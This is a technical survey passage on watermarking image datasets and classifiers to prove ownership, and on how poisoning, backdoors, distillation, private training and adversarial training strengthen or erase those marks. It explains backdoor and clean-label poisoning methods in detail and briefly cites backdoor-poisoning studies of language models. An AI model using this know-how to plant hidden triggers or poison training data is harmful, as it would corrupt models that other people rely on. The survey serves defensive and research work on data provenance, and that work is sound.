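Bouaziz and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee from a black-box test. They use a set of secret keys, each consisting of an image with random pixel values and a randomly drawn label. A model trained on the marked dataset should tend to give each key's image its label, even though the keys never appear in the dataset.

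The owner achieves this with gradient matching, the clean-label attack of Geiping and colleagues. The original attack targeted a photograph, but here each key is a noise image that no honest user will need to classify. For each key, the owner takes images that already belong to the key's class and changes each pixel by at most 16 out of 255, so that their gradient lines up with the key's. An extra term in the loss makes the changes less visible.

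The test counts how many keys have their label among the model's k most probable classes. Because the owner drew the labels at random, a model that never saw the dataset has a k/C chance of matching each key, where C is the number of classes. The p-value comes from the same binomial formula as for model watermarks, with k/C as the chance of a match. The researchers used ten keys and the model's ten most probable classes out of ImageNet's 1,000, so each key has a 1% chance of matching by luck.

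| Matches out of 10 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% |
| 8 | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |

The owner can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance without training any independent models. The researchers generated 20 keys and kept the ten that looked most promising on the owner's model, which slightly weakens this claim because the remaining labels might not be purely random. Keeping all 20 keys would remove this doubt.

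In the main test, the researchers altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 images, and trained four vision transformers on the result. On average, the models matched 87.5% of the keys, and their accuracy was 64.2%, the same as without the mark. The p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ combines the results from all four models, but eight or nine matches from a single model would still be overwhelming evidence that it was trained on the marked data. Using real test photographs as keys instead of noise lowered the match rate to 27.5%, presumably because a network can learn an arbitrary answer for noise more easily than a wrong answer for a picture it already recognises.

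If the service returns only its top class, the evidence is much weaker. Each model then matched one key out of ten, a result with a p-value of about 1% for a single suspect model. The mark also needs a minimum number of images. When only 0.01% of the dataset was altered, about 128 images, the models matched almost none of the keys.

The table compares the two methods on ImageNet. Its taggant rows give results for a typical single model instead of the pooled figures.

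| Mark | Access to the suspect | Marked images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Model's files | 12,800 (1%) | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Radioactive data | All probabilities, through a substitute | 25,600 (2%) | just under 10⁻³ |
| Data taggants, same network design | Top ten classes | 1,280 (0.1%) | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Data taggants, different family of networks | Top ten classes | 1,280 (0.1%) | about 0.1 |

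The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it works poorly across model families. When the owner prepared the mark on a ResNet and the suspect was a vision transformer, or the reverse, the models matched only about one key in ten. Within a family, the number of matches ranged from one to six. The match rate also fell, from 87.5% to 32.5%, when the suspect used an augmentation routine that the owner hadn't prepared for, though three matches out of ten would still be strong evidence.

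An owner could prepare images using several architectures at once, which made gradient matching more transferable in the attack experiments. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open what happens if the suspect trains on only part of the dataset or mixes it with other data, as a real company probably would.

### Harm to honest users

A backdoor watermark makes every model trained on the dataset less safe, including those of licensed users. Anyone who learns the trigger can make these models misclassify images, and the owner may have to reveal the trigger to a judge to prove a claim.

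Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Watermark* that any backdoor method must cause errors, because the owner identifies the model by its wrong answers. Even a version that makes the model assign marked images to random classes, rather than all to one class, causes errors. Their solution is to mark the dataset so that a model trained on it correctly classifies certain images that an ordinary model gets wrong.

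The owner can train a small network to restyle images so that a person would still give them the same label but ordinary classifiers fail on them. Training minimises the information that the restyled image's features share with the original's, while a second term in the loss keeps each class recognisable. Because the restyled images look odd, the owner doesn't publish them, but instead makes faint changes to ordinary, correctly labelled images that teach a network to handle this one style but no other. To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether its confidence in the true class stays nearly as high on restyled images as on the originals.

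The table gives results with 10% of the images marked. The last two columns show how often a marked model and an unmarked model misclassify the verification images. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor.

| Dataset | Mark | Clean accuracy | Verification success | Errors, marked model | Errors, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sleeper Agent | 90.7% | 93% | 93% | 9% |
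| CIFAR-10 | Domain watermark | 90.9% | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Sleeper Agent | 56.8% | 87% | 87% | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Domain watermark | 59.1% | 58% | 42% | 94% |

Making the mark harmless also weakens the signal. A marked model can hardly do better on restyled images than on ordinary ones, so its accuracy on ordinary images limits the success rate. Guo and colleagues consider this limit unavoidable for a harmless mark. The p-value was 10⁻⁵⁴ on CIFAR-10 but only 10⁻⁶ on Tiny ImageNet.

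Domain watermarking may also lead to false accusations. Unlike a backdoor, which makes a model do something no honest developer would want, a domain watermark makes it good at classifying difficult images. A developer who trained on more varied pictures might get the same skill honestly. The experiments don't measure this risk. The unmarked models failed on most restyled images, but they had trained on the same small datasets.

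*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) also uses difficult images, but selects them from those already in the dataset. The name comes from honeytokens, fake records that companies plant in databases to expose intruders.

1. Split the dataset in half and train a model on each half. Score each image by its loss under the model that didn't see it, and select the images with the highest losses.
2. Train a model without the selected images.
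3. Train another model with them, then alter each one slightly to widen the gap between its losses under the two models. Keep the labels unchanged.
4. Repeat the third step 20 times.
5. Query the suspect model with the altered images. If its loss on an image is much lower than that of the model from the second step, conclude that the suspect trained on that image.

For example, if the owner's model gives the true class a probability of 0.02, its loss is 3.9. If the suspect model gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.1, and the gap is 3.8. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the gap for altered images was typically 1 to 10 between models that had trained on them and models that hadn't. For most randomly chosen images, the gap was less than 0.1.

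Zhu and colleagues altered 100 (1%) of the 10,015 photographs in the skin dataset. Their test correctly identified 81% of the altered images as training data when the model had trained on them, and 87% as unused when it hadn't. On a set of abdominal scans, these rates were 86% and 82.5%. BadNets was nearly perfect on the abdominal scans but slightly worse overall than their method on the skin photographs. The owner's choice of network mattered less than it does for data taggants, since images prepared on one design worked at least as well on three others.

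The test flags individual images but gives no p-value for the model as a whole. Its false-alarm rates are 13% and 17.5%, so one flagged image is weak evidence. Eighty flagged images out of 100 is stronger evidence, since only 13 would be expected at the lower rate if the model wasn't trained on the dataset, but the owner can't treat the images as 100 independent draws. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset but is better than the owner's model at hard images in general would have a lower loss on many of them at once.

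The evidence that the method is harmless also has a weakness. Marked models classified 99% of the altered skin photographs correctly, compared with 1% for BadNets, but they had trained on those same photographs with correct labels and could have memorised the answers. The result does show that the method does not deliberately introduce errors, which is its main advantage over a backdoor.

### Marking one image in a hundred

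A contributor to a large dataset may own too few images to mark 10% of it, and a data broker who inspects the images may notice the marks if that many carry them. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) proposes a method called DIP for marking rates of 1% or less. The paper considers a broker who sells contributors' data to model developers without telling or paying the contributors.

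DIP uses one trigger with two target classes. The contributor picks a varied set of images, adds the trigger to each, and labels 20% as one class and 80% as the other. A model trained on them should assign new triggered images to the two classes in about the same proportions. The owner runs a Wilcoxon test on the labels and a randomisation test on the proportions, then keeps the smaller of the two p-values.

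When 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) were marked and the trigger was a small white patch, models put 99.6% of triggered test images in one of the two classes. Across five triggers, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. A trigger that warps each image differently was too hard to learn with only 1% of images marked, and both tests failed to detect it on CIFAR-10.

Taking the smaller p-value makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a model that wasn't trained on the dataset, the chance that at least one test flags it can be nearly 10%. The owner can correct for this by requiring a p-value below 2.5%. The correction wouldn't have changed the results for the independent models in the paper, whose p-values were all close to 1.

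Wang and colleagues compared DIP with five earlier marks on CIFAR-10, including those by Li, Guo, Bouaziz and their colleagues, marking 0.2% to 1% of the images. When the suspect model returned only labels, DIP worked with as few as 200 marked images (0.4%), and every other mark failed.

Much of this failure comes from the statistical test. In related experiments at a rate of 1%, models trained with random rotations, crops or changes in brightness still gave the target label to 93% to 96% of images with Li and colleagues' trigger, but the label-only test found no significant evidence. Even if an independent model chose the target class half the time, the chance of 93 matches out of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁰. DIP's own Wilcoxon test behaves the same way. On handwritten digits with the warping trigger, it gave a p-value of 1.0 although 74% of the images landed in the two target classes. The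 test seems to require near-perfect success, so a simple count of matches would probably have detected several of the older marks.

When the suspect model returned probabilities, most of the older marks passed at most of these rates. The domain watermark did worst, presumably because a model needs more examples to learn a new visual style than to learn a patch.

DIP also has a version for models that return probabilities. For each triggered image with the target label, the contributor adds three copies with the true label. The model learns to give the target class a probability of about 25% on triggered images and still classifies them correctly, so the mark does less harm than an ordinary backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the p-values ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁷, and detection worked even with the warping trigger. However, a broker who looks for duplicates might notice near-identical images with conflicting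 labels.

### Chest X-rays

Medical scans are difficult to mark. A chest X-ray can exceed 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, and developers shrink it before training, which can blur away a fine pattern. X-rays are also grey and look much alike, so a strong mark is easy to see and could hide details that a doctor needs.

Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, train a network that draws a different faint pattern on each X-ray, concentrated in the regions that matter most to a classifier. Part of the network's loss penalises fine detail, so that the pattern survives when the image is shrunk. The owner marks only images that show a chosen finding, such as an enlarged heart, and leaves their labels unchanged. The pattern hides the finding in these images from a stand-in classifier, so a new model has to rely on the pattern to fit the label. To test a suspect model, the owner adds patterns to X-rays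 without the finding and uses a paired t-test to check whether the model now predicts it.

The experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The model trained on marked data reported the finding in every test image that had the pattern but didn't show the finding. Its accuracy on images without the pattern was 84.9%, compared with 81.9% for a model trained on unmarked data. The mark is unlikely to have improved the classifier, so the gap probably reflects variation between short training runs.

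The pattern raised the probability of the finding by an average of 0.84 in the marked model, with a p-value of 10⁻⁵³. In an independent model, it raised the probability by 0.26, with a p-value of 0.41. An earlier method that the researchers adapted gave a rise of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.058, nearly low enough for a false accusation. The patterns affect independent models because the generator learns to fool an ordinary classifier, and adversarial examples often work on other models too. Without the margin τ, a rise of 0.26 would almost certainly have counted as proof, so the choice of margin determined whether the test cleared the independent model.

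X-Mark is also a backdoor, so it can harm honest users. A hospital that trained on the marked data with permission would have a classifier that reports disease in healthy patients whenever the pattern is present. Kulkarni and colleagues preserve the diagnostic quality of the images, but this doesn't protect the models trained on them.

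## What does a poisoning attack do to a model's ownership mark?

A company may unknowingly train on someone else's poisoned images in the same run as the trigger set that embeds its watermark. If it tests the watermark before release, it will find out whether the poison has ruined it and can train again. Damage is harder to notice if a thief later trains a stolen copy on poisoned images, because the company will see the effect only when it tests the suspect model.

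### One backdoor after another

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first used a trigger that slightly warps the image and targeted class 1. They planted the second by training the network further on images that had a small pixel pattern and were labeled class 0. As the network learned the second backdoor, the first backdoor's attack success rate fell steadily, and clearly further than it did under continued training on ordinary images.

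A later backdoor tended to coexist with an earlier one if both had the same target class, but weakened it if the targets differed. The researchers suggest that images with any kind of trigger lie in a shared region of the feature space, away from ordinary images. If both backdoors have the same target, the second round of training would strengthen the region's association with that class. If the targets differ, it would associate the region with the new class, so the model would tend to assign images with the first trigger to that class too.

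They used this effect to catch attackers in federated learning, where participants train copies of a model on their own images and a server merges the results. Before sending the model out, the server plants a watermark in it using handwritten characters that carry a trigger and are labelled class 8. In the CIFAR-10 tests, watermark accuracy fell below 5% in 99% of the models returned by an attacker who had planted a backdoor for class 0, but in only 4% to 10% of those returned by honest participants. In a related test, most honest participants' models kept a watermark accuracy above 50%. One attacked model classified the characters as class 0 both with and without the watermark's trigger, as the explanation predicts.

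The server's watermark is probably weaker than an owner's, because the server trains it in only five short steps each round. But the test also favours the watermark. A ResNet rescales its features using stored averages, and the researchers reset these to their planting-phase values before each test. Without the reset, honest participants' training also wore the watermark away. An owner who can only query a suspect model can't reset its averages, so ordinary further training may be almost as damaging as a second backdoor.

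Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted ten backdoors in a network, one after another, with ten passes of training for each. The first, a single-pixel trigger, worked 92% of the time at the start, 41% after the second backdoor and 2% after the third. Some backdoors recovered. A BadNets trigger's success rate fell to 45%, then returned to 100% when the network learned another trigger with similar pixels.

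Besides conflicting labels, forgetting may also cause such losses. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) predicts that old backdoors will fade whenever an attacker trains in new ones, because networks tend to forget earlier behaviour once training switches to a different kind of data.

### Both in the same training run

When an attacker plants the second backdoor later, the new training data contain no examples of the first, so training does nothing to stop the network from forgetting it. In the company's case, every pass through the data includes both the trigger set and the poison. If the network starts to lose the watermark, its loss on the trigger images rises, and training adjusts the weights to lower it again. The sequential experiments therefore can't show how poison affects a watermark in the same training set.

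Li, He and colleagues also planted their ten triggers together, which is a closer match. Each trigger had 500 images, or 5,000 in total (10% of CIFAR-10). Across four network designs, the triggers worked an average of 98.5% of the time when they shared a target class and 86.4% when their targets were random.

Two triggers account for most of that gap. With random targets, they worked only 52% and 42% of the time, while the other eight each worked about 89% of the time or more. One is a checkerboard and the other is an altered version of it. If they had different targets, the network was learning contradictory answers for nearly the same pattern. With a shared target, both worked almost every time.

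With 50 images per trigger (0.1% of the training set), the averages fell to 83% for a shared target and 66% for random ones. With ten images per trigger, they were 33% and 23%. The researchers attributed failures at such low poisoning rates to weak triggers rather than competition between them.

A watermark should usually survive in a model that someone else has also poisoned, provided that its trigger images don't resemble the poisoner's trigger. This is an inference, because the experiments used ordinary backdoors rather than a set of unrelated pictures with random labels. Such pictures share no pattern that a poisoner could easily imitate by accident. Duddu and colleagues also note that larger networks memorise both watermarks and poison more effectively, so the two need not compete for capacity.

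Evidence from language models is similar but inconclusive. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trigger phrases planted together all worked. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a language model with an owner's watermark that later acquires an attacker's backdoor, but its formal set-up assumes that the watermark survives.

### How much can a watermark lose?

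An ownership claim can succeed even if the suspect model has lost most of the watermark. If 100 trigger images have random labels from ten classes, an independent model has, by the binomial formula, less than a one-in-1,000 chance of matching 21 or more labels and less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 28 or more. A watermark that started with 100 matches can therefore lose 79 and still meet the one-in-1,000 standard, or lose 72 and still meet the one-in-a-million standard. With 100 classes, six matches are enough for the one-in-1,000 standard.

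Other kinds of trigger set can lose fewer matches before the ownership check fails. With trigger images that share one noise pattern and one label, the owner needs 49 matches on CIFAR-10 just to keep false claims down to about 5%.

The table compares both thresholds with the measured results. It uses a backdoor's success rate as an approximation of watermark accuracy.

| Case | Success rate | Random labels (21 needed) | Fixed noise (49 needed) |
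|---|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers together, shared target, average | 98.5% | passes | passes |
| Ten triggers together, random targets, average | 86.4% | passes | passes |
| Ten triggers together, random targets, weakest | 42% | passes | fails |
| Single pixel, after one later backdoor | 41% | passes | fails |
| Single pixel, after two later backdoors | 2% | fails | fails |
| Server's watermark, honest participant | mostly above 50% | passes | usually passes |
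| Server's watermark, attacker | near 0% | fails | fails |

With random labels, 41 matches would have a p-value of about 5 in 10¹⁶, so a single later backdoor could destroy more than half of the watermark and still leave overwhelming evidence of ownership. After a second backdoor, the owner would have fewer matches than expected by chance.

The owner may be able to recover a lost watermark by retraining the model on its original clean training data, without the trigger set. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) tried this on watermarked models that had lost accuracy on the trigger set through fine-tuning. Watermark accuracy rose again, in some cases to 100%, as long as fine-tuning hadn't moved the parameters too far. The idea is that only a model that once had the watermark should improve in this way.

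The owner can use this method only if the suspect service lets customers fine-tune its model, or if an impartial examiner has the model's files. Ngo and colleagues studied fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would also work after someone adds a second backdoor. If a stranger had poisoned the original training data, retraining on that data might restore the effect of the poison along with the owner's mark.

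### Poison without a trigger

A poisoner may instead want the model to misclassify one photograph or one class, without any trigger. No published experiment appears to measure how this affects an ownership watermark or a fingerprint based on decision boundaries. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, present their software as a foundation for the first systematic evaluation of side effects between defences and attacks, which suggests that such gaps are common. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning (deleting less important weights or neurons), distillation and adversarial training as ways to invalidate a fingerprint, but not poisoning.

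The closest measurement is in *VerIDeep* (2018), which describes a test for whether someone has tampered with a model. The attacker poisoned a small traffic-sign classifier so that it got worse at recognising stop signs but not other signs. The owner then checked whether the model's outputs had changed on a few images. When those images weren't selected for their sensitivity to changes in the model, the check detected only 41.6% of the modifications.

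This result is poor for a tampering test but mildly encouraging for an ownership test, because an owner wants the outputs to stay the same. It suggests that poison aimed at one class often doesn't change the model's answers on other images. But ownership tests use unusual images, and poisoning may affect the answers on those differently.

The following claims about watermarks are inferences. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) illustrates a targeted attack as a small opening in the decision boundary that puts one dog picture in the "parrot" class. An opening that small would probably miss nearly all of the trigger images. An attack on a whole class could do more harm. If the owner gave 100 trigger images random labels from ten classes, about ten would have the attacked class's label. Losing all ten would leave 90 matches, far more than the 21 needed. But if every trigger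 image has the same label and the poisoner happens to attack that class, the owner could lose the entire watermark.

Fingerprints that use decision boundaries need a separate estimate of poisoning's effect. In *IPGuard* (2019), the owner makes this kind of fingerprint by picking two classes at random, searching for an image close to the boundary between them, and repeating until there are enough images. A copy should give most of these images the same labels as the original model does.

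Ten classes form 45 pairs. An attack that moves the boundary between two of them would directly affect about 2% of the fingerprint images, and one that moves every boundary of a single class would affect nine pairs, or 20%. These figures leave out the small shifts that any further training causes in all the boundaries, which matter because images close to a boundary are the first to change label. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) analyses fingerprint images that change label more often than genuine inputs when someone modifies the model.

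One measure of an image's sensitivity is the share of modified models that disagree with the original model about its label. If 18 out of 30 disagree, the score is 0.6. An owner could use this measure by retraining copies of the model on poisoned data and discarding the fingerprint images whose labels change most often. The remaining images would tend to lie further from the decision boundary, where, according to *IPGuard*, independent models are also more likely to agree with the original. The fingerprint would then survive poisoning better but be less able to distinguish the owner's model from independent ones.

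Poisoning does not interfere with the fingerprint if the poison was already in the owner's training data. The owner takes the fingerprint from the finished model, so the fingerprint already reflects any boundary that the poison moved, and an exact copy of the model has the same boundary.

### A copy can keep the poison and lose the watermark

When a thief distils the model with clean images, the new network usually doesn't inherit ordinary backdoors, because it never sees the trigger. But some poisoning attacks need no artificial trigger during training. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that finds a pattern many ordinary images already contain, such as similar colours in one corner, and changes only those images' labels. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by copying the pattern into any picture.

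The tests on ImageNet used training sets with 3% or 5% of the images relabelled, roughly 38,000 or 64,000. A BadNets backdoor worked 99% of the time in the original networks and about 0.1% of the time in networks distilled from them with clean images. The new backdoors still worked 95% to 99% of the time after distillation, but they disappeared when the images the thief used for distillation included none from the target class.

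A copy of a model that has both an ordinary watermark and this kind of poison could therefore keep only the poison. Lee and colleagues didn't test the two together, but they present the persistence of hidden behaviour as a problem for both ownership verification and security. The owner couldn't safely use the surviving poison as proof of ownership, since other models trained on the same web images might have it too.

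### Does a watermark make a model easier to attack?

Zhu, Liang and colleagues found in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) that several watermarks make a classifier much easier to fool with adversarial examples. They attribute this to training the network to give wrong answers on the trigger set, which teaches it a shortcut from some simple feature to the chosen class. An attacker who searches for small changes that cause errors will tend to find that shortcut, and the changes don't have to match the secret trigger exactly.

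The experiments used Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One attack applied the same pattern of at most 200 altered pixels to every image. The other altered up to 50 pixels, chosen separately for each image. Both limits are less than 0.5% of an image's pixels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Success with one pattern | Success with a pattern per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
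| Entangled watermark, shared trigger | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Certified watermark, shared trigger | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MEA-Defender, images mixed from two classes | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Margin-based watermark, wrong labels without a trigger | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Proposed remedy, correct labels | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

The single pattern fooled models with three of the four older watermarks about 30 times as often as it fooled the unmarked model. The margin-based watermark looks much safer, but its method includes adversarial training on the trigger set, which hides some of the weakness. When Zhu, Liang and colleagues gave a model with this watermark and an unmarked model the same adversarial training on all the data, the watermarked model was still easier to fool.

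An attacker can sometimes work from an imitation of the model instead of the model's files. Patterns that the researchers found on an imitation of the MEA-Defender model also fooled the original 48% of the time, compared with 16% for patterns from an ordinary model. A watermark that survives imitation better makes the imitation more useful for planning an attack.

The researchers argue that this conflict affects every watermark that relies on wrong answers. Their experiments support this for methods designed to survive imitation, which often change the decision boundaries greatly. On CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender's network misclassified nearly 5% of its own training images. When the researchers removed those images from the thief's queries, watermark accuracy in the imitation fell from 88% to 30%, so the imitation had learned much of the watermark from those errors. They didn't run the same attacks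 on the older scheme of 100 abstract pictures, which may create a weaker shortcut.

The proposed remedy is to watermark the model by training it to correctly classify pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong. A diffusion model generates these pictures, which clearly belong to a class. The owner also smooths the model's output probabilities and trains it to answer consistently when part of a picture is missing, so that an imitation learns the same skill more easily. Watermark accuracy in imitations was 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Imagenette, higher than for any of the four older watermarks.

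A strong independent model might also recognise these difficult pictures. The owner therefore keeps a second set of generated pictures that the watermarked model still gets wrong, and subtracts the suspect model's accuracy on that set from its accuracy on the trigger set. An independent model that is good at hard pictures should do well on both sets, so the difference should be close to zero. For the unmarked models in the experiments, the difference was between −1% and 0.2%.

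## Do defences against poisoning erase the proof of ownership?

A network learns an owner's backdoor watermark in the same way as an attacker's backdoor, so a defence that removes one should also remove the other. The defence is based only on the images and the parameters, neither of which shows who planted a backdoor.

This argument is strong when the attacker and the owner plant the same kind of backdoor. But owners can also rely on faint changes spread over thousands of images, or on traits that nobody planted, and a defence against backdoors may not remove these. An owner can also add the watermark after running the defence.

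Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to see which defences work in combination with which ownership tests. The defences were differentially private training and adversarial training. The ownership tests were a watermark of 100 trigger images, radioactive data with 10% of the training set marked, and dataset inference. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The trigger images had random labels and came from a different dataset, such as traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 models.

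### Private training

Training is differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one image and any set Q of possible models,

P(the first training set gives a model in Q) ≤ e^ε × P(the second gives a model in Q) + δ.

Szyller and Asokan used ε = 3 and a δ of at most one in 100,000. Apart from δ, one image can therefore make any outcome at most about 20 times as likely. The usual algorithm achieves this by changing each training step:

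1. Compute the gradient for each image separately.
2. Shorten every gradient that exceeds a fixed length.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise, and only then change the parameters.

A network memorises an odd picture with a random label through unusually large gradients. The second step shortens these gradients, and the third partly hides them in noise. The table shows the effect. The radioactive signal measures how much lower a model's loss is on marked images than on the unmarked originals, and the researchers accepted 0.01 or more as proof.

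| Dataset | Clean accuracy, private model with watermark | Watermark accuracy, ordinary training | Watermark accuracy, private training | Radioactive signal, ordinary training | Radioactive signal, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 97% | 36% | 0.284 | 0.091 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 99% | 30% | 0.191 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38% | 97% | 12% | 0.202 | 0.19 |

Dataset inference was unaffected, with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or less on all three datasets.

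Szyller and Asokan count a drop of more than 30 percentage points in watermark accuracy as a conflict, so by their criterion the watermark fails on every dataset. A judge would instead look at how many matches remain. By the binomial formula, an independent model has about a 3 in a trillion chance of reaching 36 matches out of 100, and about a 2 in 100 million chance of reaching 30, so both results are still very strong evidence of copying. Only the CIFAR-10 result, with 12 matches, is not, because an independent model would reach that many 30% of the time.

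That CIFAR-10 model is also a poor test case because few people would want to steal it. It classifies 38% of images correctly, compared with 92% for an unprotected model. The researchers chose its architecture because it could support all three ownership tests, and they note that other private methods reach higher accuracy. It is still unclear how well a trigger set would work in an accurate private classifier of photographs.

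Private training does leave the owner with a smaller margin of matches. A watermark that starts with 30 matches can lose only nine before it falls below the one-in-1,000 standard.

According to Szyller and Asokan, the radioactive mark survived because many marked images push the parameters in the same few directions. Limiting each image's influence does little when thousands of images push the same way. An attacker's backdoor with hundreds of images and one shared trigger has the same advantage. Private training could therefore weaken the effect of the owner's unrelated pictures more than that of the attacker's poison.

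### Adversarial training

Adversarial training barely affected the watermark, at 97% to 99% on all three datasets, but the watermark made the defence less effective.

| Dataset | Accuracy on adversarial examples, no watermark | Accuracy on adversarial examples, watermark | Radioactive signal, ordinary training | Radioactive signal, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 88% | 0.284 | 0.001 |
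| Fashion-MNIST | 69% | 51% | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 0.202 | 0.003 |

Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network represents the trigger images much like ordinary ones, even though the two look nothing alike. Since the trigger images have random labels, an attacker can then find a wrong answer close to many ordinary images. This fits the finding in the previous section that several watermarks make a classifier easier to fool.

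Radioactive data was weakened far more. Its marks are small pixel changes, much like adversarial examples, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such changes.

*Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, a dataset watermark made from a visible patch still worked 100% of the time. Narcissus, a faint trigger that changes no pixel by more than 16 out of 255, worked only 10% of the time. Isotope, which blends one fixed picture faintly into the marked images, gave a p-value of 0.22, too high to prove ownership. Dataset inference still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴.

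Whether a mark survives adversarial training depends on its form, not its purpose. An attacker's visible patch should therefore survive as well as an owner's, and an attacker's faint trigger should disappear as easily as an owner's.

Dataset inference passed every one of these tests, but its known false alarms on similar data limit how useful that is.

A conflict between a defence and an ownership mark may harm a party that didn't choose the defence. Szyller and Asokan describe a company that buys radioactive data from one supplier, pays a second to train the model and embed a watermark, and asks for adversarial training because it worries about evasion. The data supplier would lose its mark, and the company would get a less robust model than it expected. They recommend that suppliers say in advance which kinds of training their products can't withstand.

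### Attempts to keep both

Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker settings. For adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, they reduced the largest pixel change from 0.25 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed the conflict with the watermark but left the model with no meaningful protection against larger changes. A similar reduction on CIFAR-10 didn't remove the conflict.

Using 25 trigger images instead of 100 improved robustness, though not enough on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. The researchers consider the weaker watermark a drawback, because the chance of a false match on CIFAR-10 rises from about 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸. Both probabilities are lower than any court would require, so an owner could easily accept the weaker watermark.

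Under private training, watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all three values of ε tested. Marking 20% or 35% of the data did not preserve the radioactive signal under adversarial training, and it lowered clean accuracy.

They then applied the defence only to the ordinary images and trained on the marked ones without it, using a separate optimiser. For private training, this raised watermark accuracy from 36% to 97% on MNIST, from 30% to 99% on Fashion-MNIST and from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10. They still call the CIFAR-10 result a conflict, but an independent model would have about a 1 in 10⁴² chance of 67 matches.

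The privacy guarantee for the ordinary images should still hold even though some training steps are unprotected, because those steps use only the trigger images, which contain nobody's personal data.

The same change hardly helped with adversarial training. Accuracy on adversarial examples stayed at 51% on Fashion-MNIST and rose only from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10, while the radioactive signal stayed at 0.004 or less.

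Separate training avoids the problem in the original argument by exempting the marked images from the defence. A stranger's poisoned images still go through the protected steps. But the method works only if whoever trains the model knows which images are marked, so a company that trains on another party's marked dataset can't use it.

### A rule for predicting conflicts

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) propose a rule that predicts, without training any models, whether two mechanisms will conflict when a developer applies one after the other. Either mechanism may be a defence or an ownership mark.

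1. Check whether A and B act at the same stage: before, during or after training. If they do, expect a conflict when B changes the whole model or all the data, because it will overwrite what A did. Otherwise expect none.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether A makes use of a weakness, such as a network's ability to learn backdoors. If it doesn't, expect no conflict.
3. If A does use a weakness, expect a conflict when B reduces that weakness, even if nobody designed B for that purpose.

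For example, an owner plants a backdoor watermark before training and relies on the network learning it. Fine-tuning on clean data weakens backdoors, so under the rule it should conflict with the watermark. Dataset inference takes place after training and changes nothing, so under the rule it should work on a fine-tuned model.

The rule had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight pairs from earlier research and 86% on 30 new pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rule's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict whenever both mechanisms act at the same stage, scored 40% and 36%.

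Both high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers refined their rule using the earlier research, so the eight pairs weren't a fresh test. Only seven of the 30 new pairs conflicted, and the rule predicted five of them. All five were backdoor marks followed by fine-tuning or pruning, where the original argument is most obviously right.

In one of the two conflicts that the rule missed, dataset inference stopped working after the developer trained a face classifier to treat men and women more equally. The researchers suspect that this kind of training moves the decision boundaries, which dataset inference measures. A fingerprint can therefore fail even though there is no planted behaviour to remove.

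Duddu and colleagues also write that adversarial training suppresses backdoor watermarks, citing Szyller and Asokan. In the cited results, however, the watermark survived and robustness fell. The rule correctly predicts that adversarial training and backdoor watermarking conflict, but an owner who relied on the explanation would check the watermark and overlook the loss of robustness.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

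For the new pairs, Duddu and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, a set of face photographs that their classifier sorts by whether the person is under 30. As the watermark, they added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to 10% of the training images (6,000 in Fashion-MNIST and about 1,200 in UTKFace). To remove backdoors, they either fine-tuned the last layers on a clean 10% of the training data or pruned the network by deleting parameters that seemed to serve a backdoor. The figures are averages over five runs.

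| Dataset | Watermark accuracy, untreated | After fine-tuning | After pruning | Clean accuracy, untreated | Clean accuracy, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
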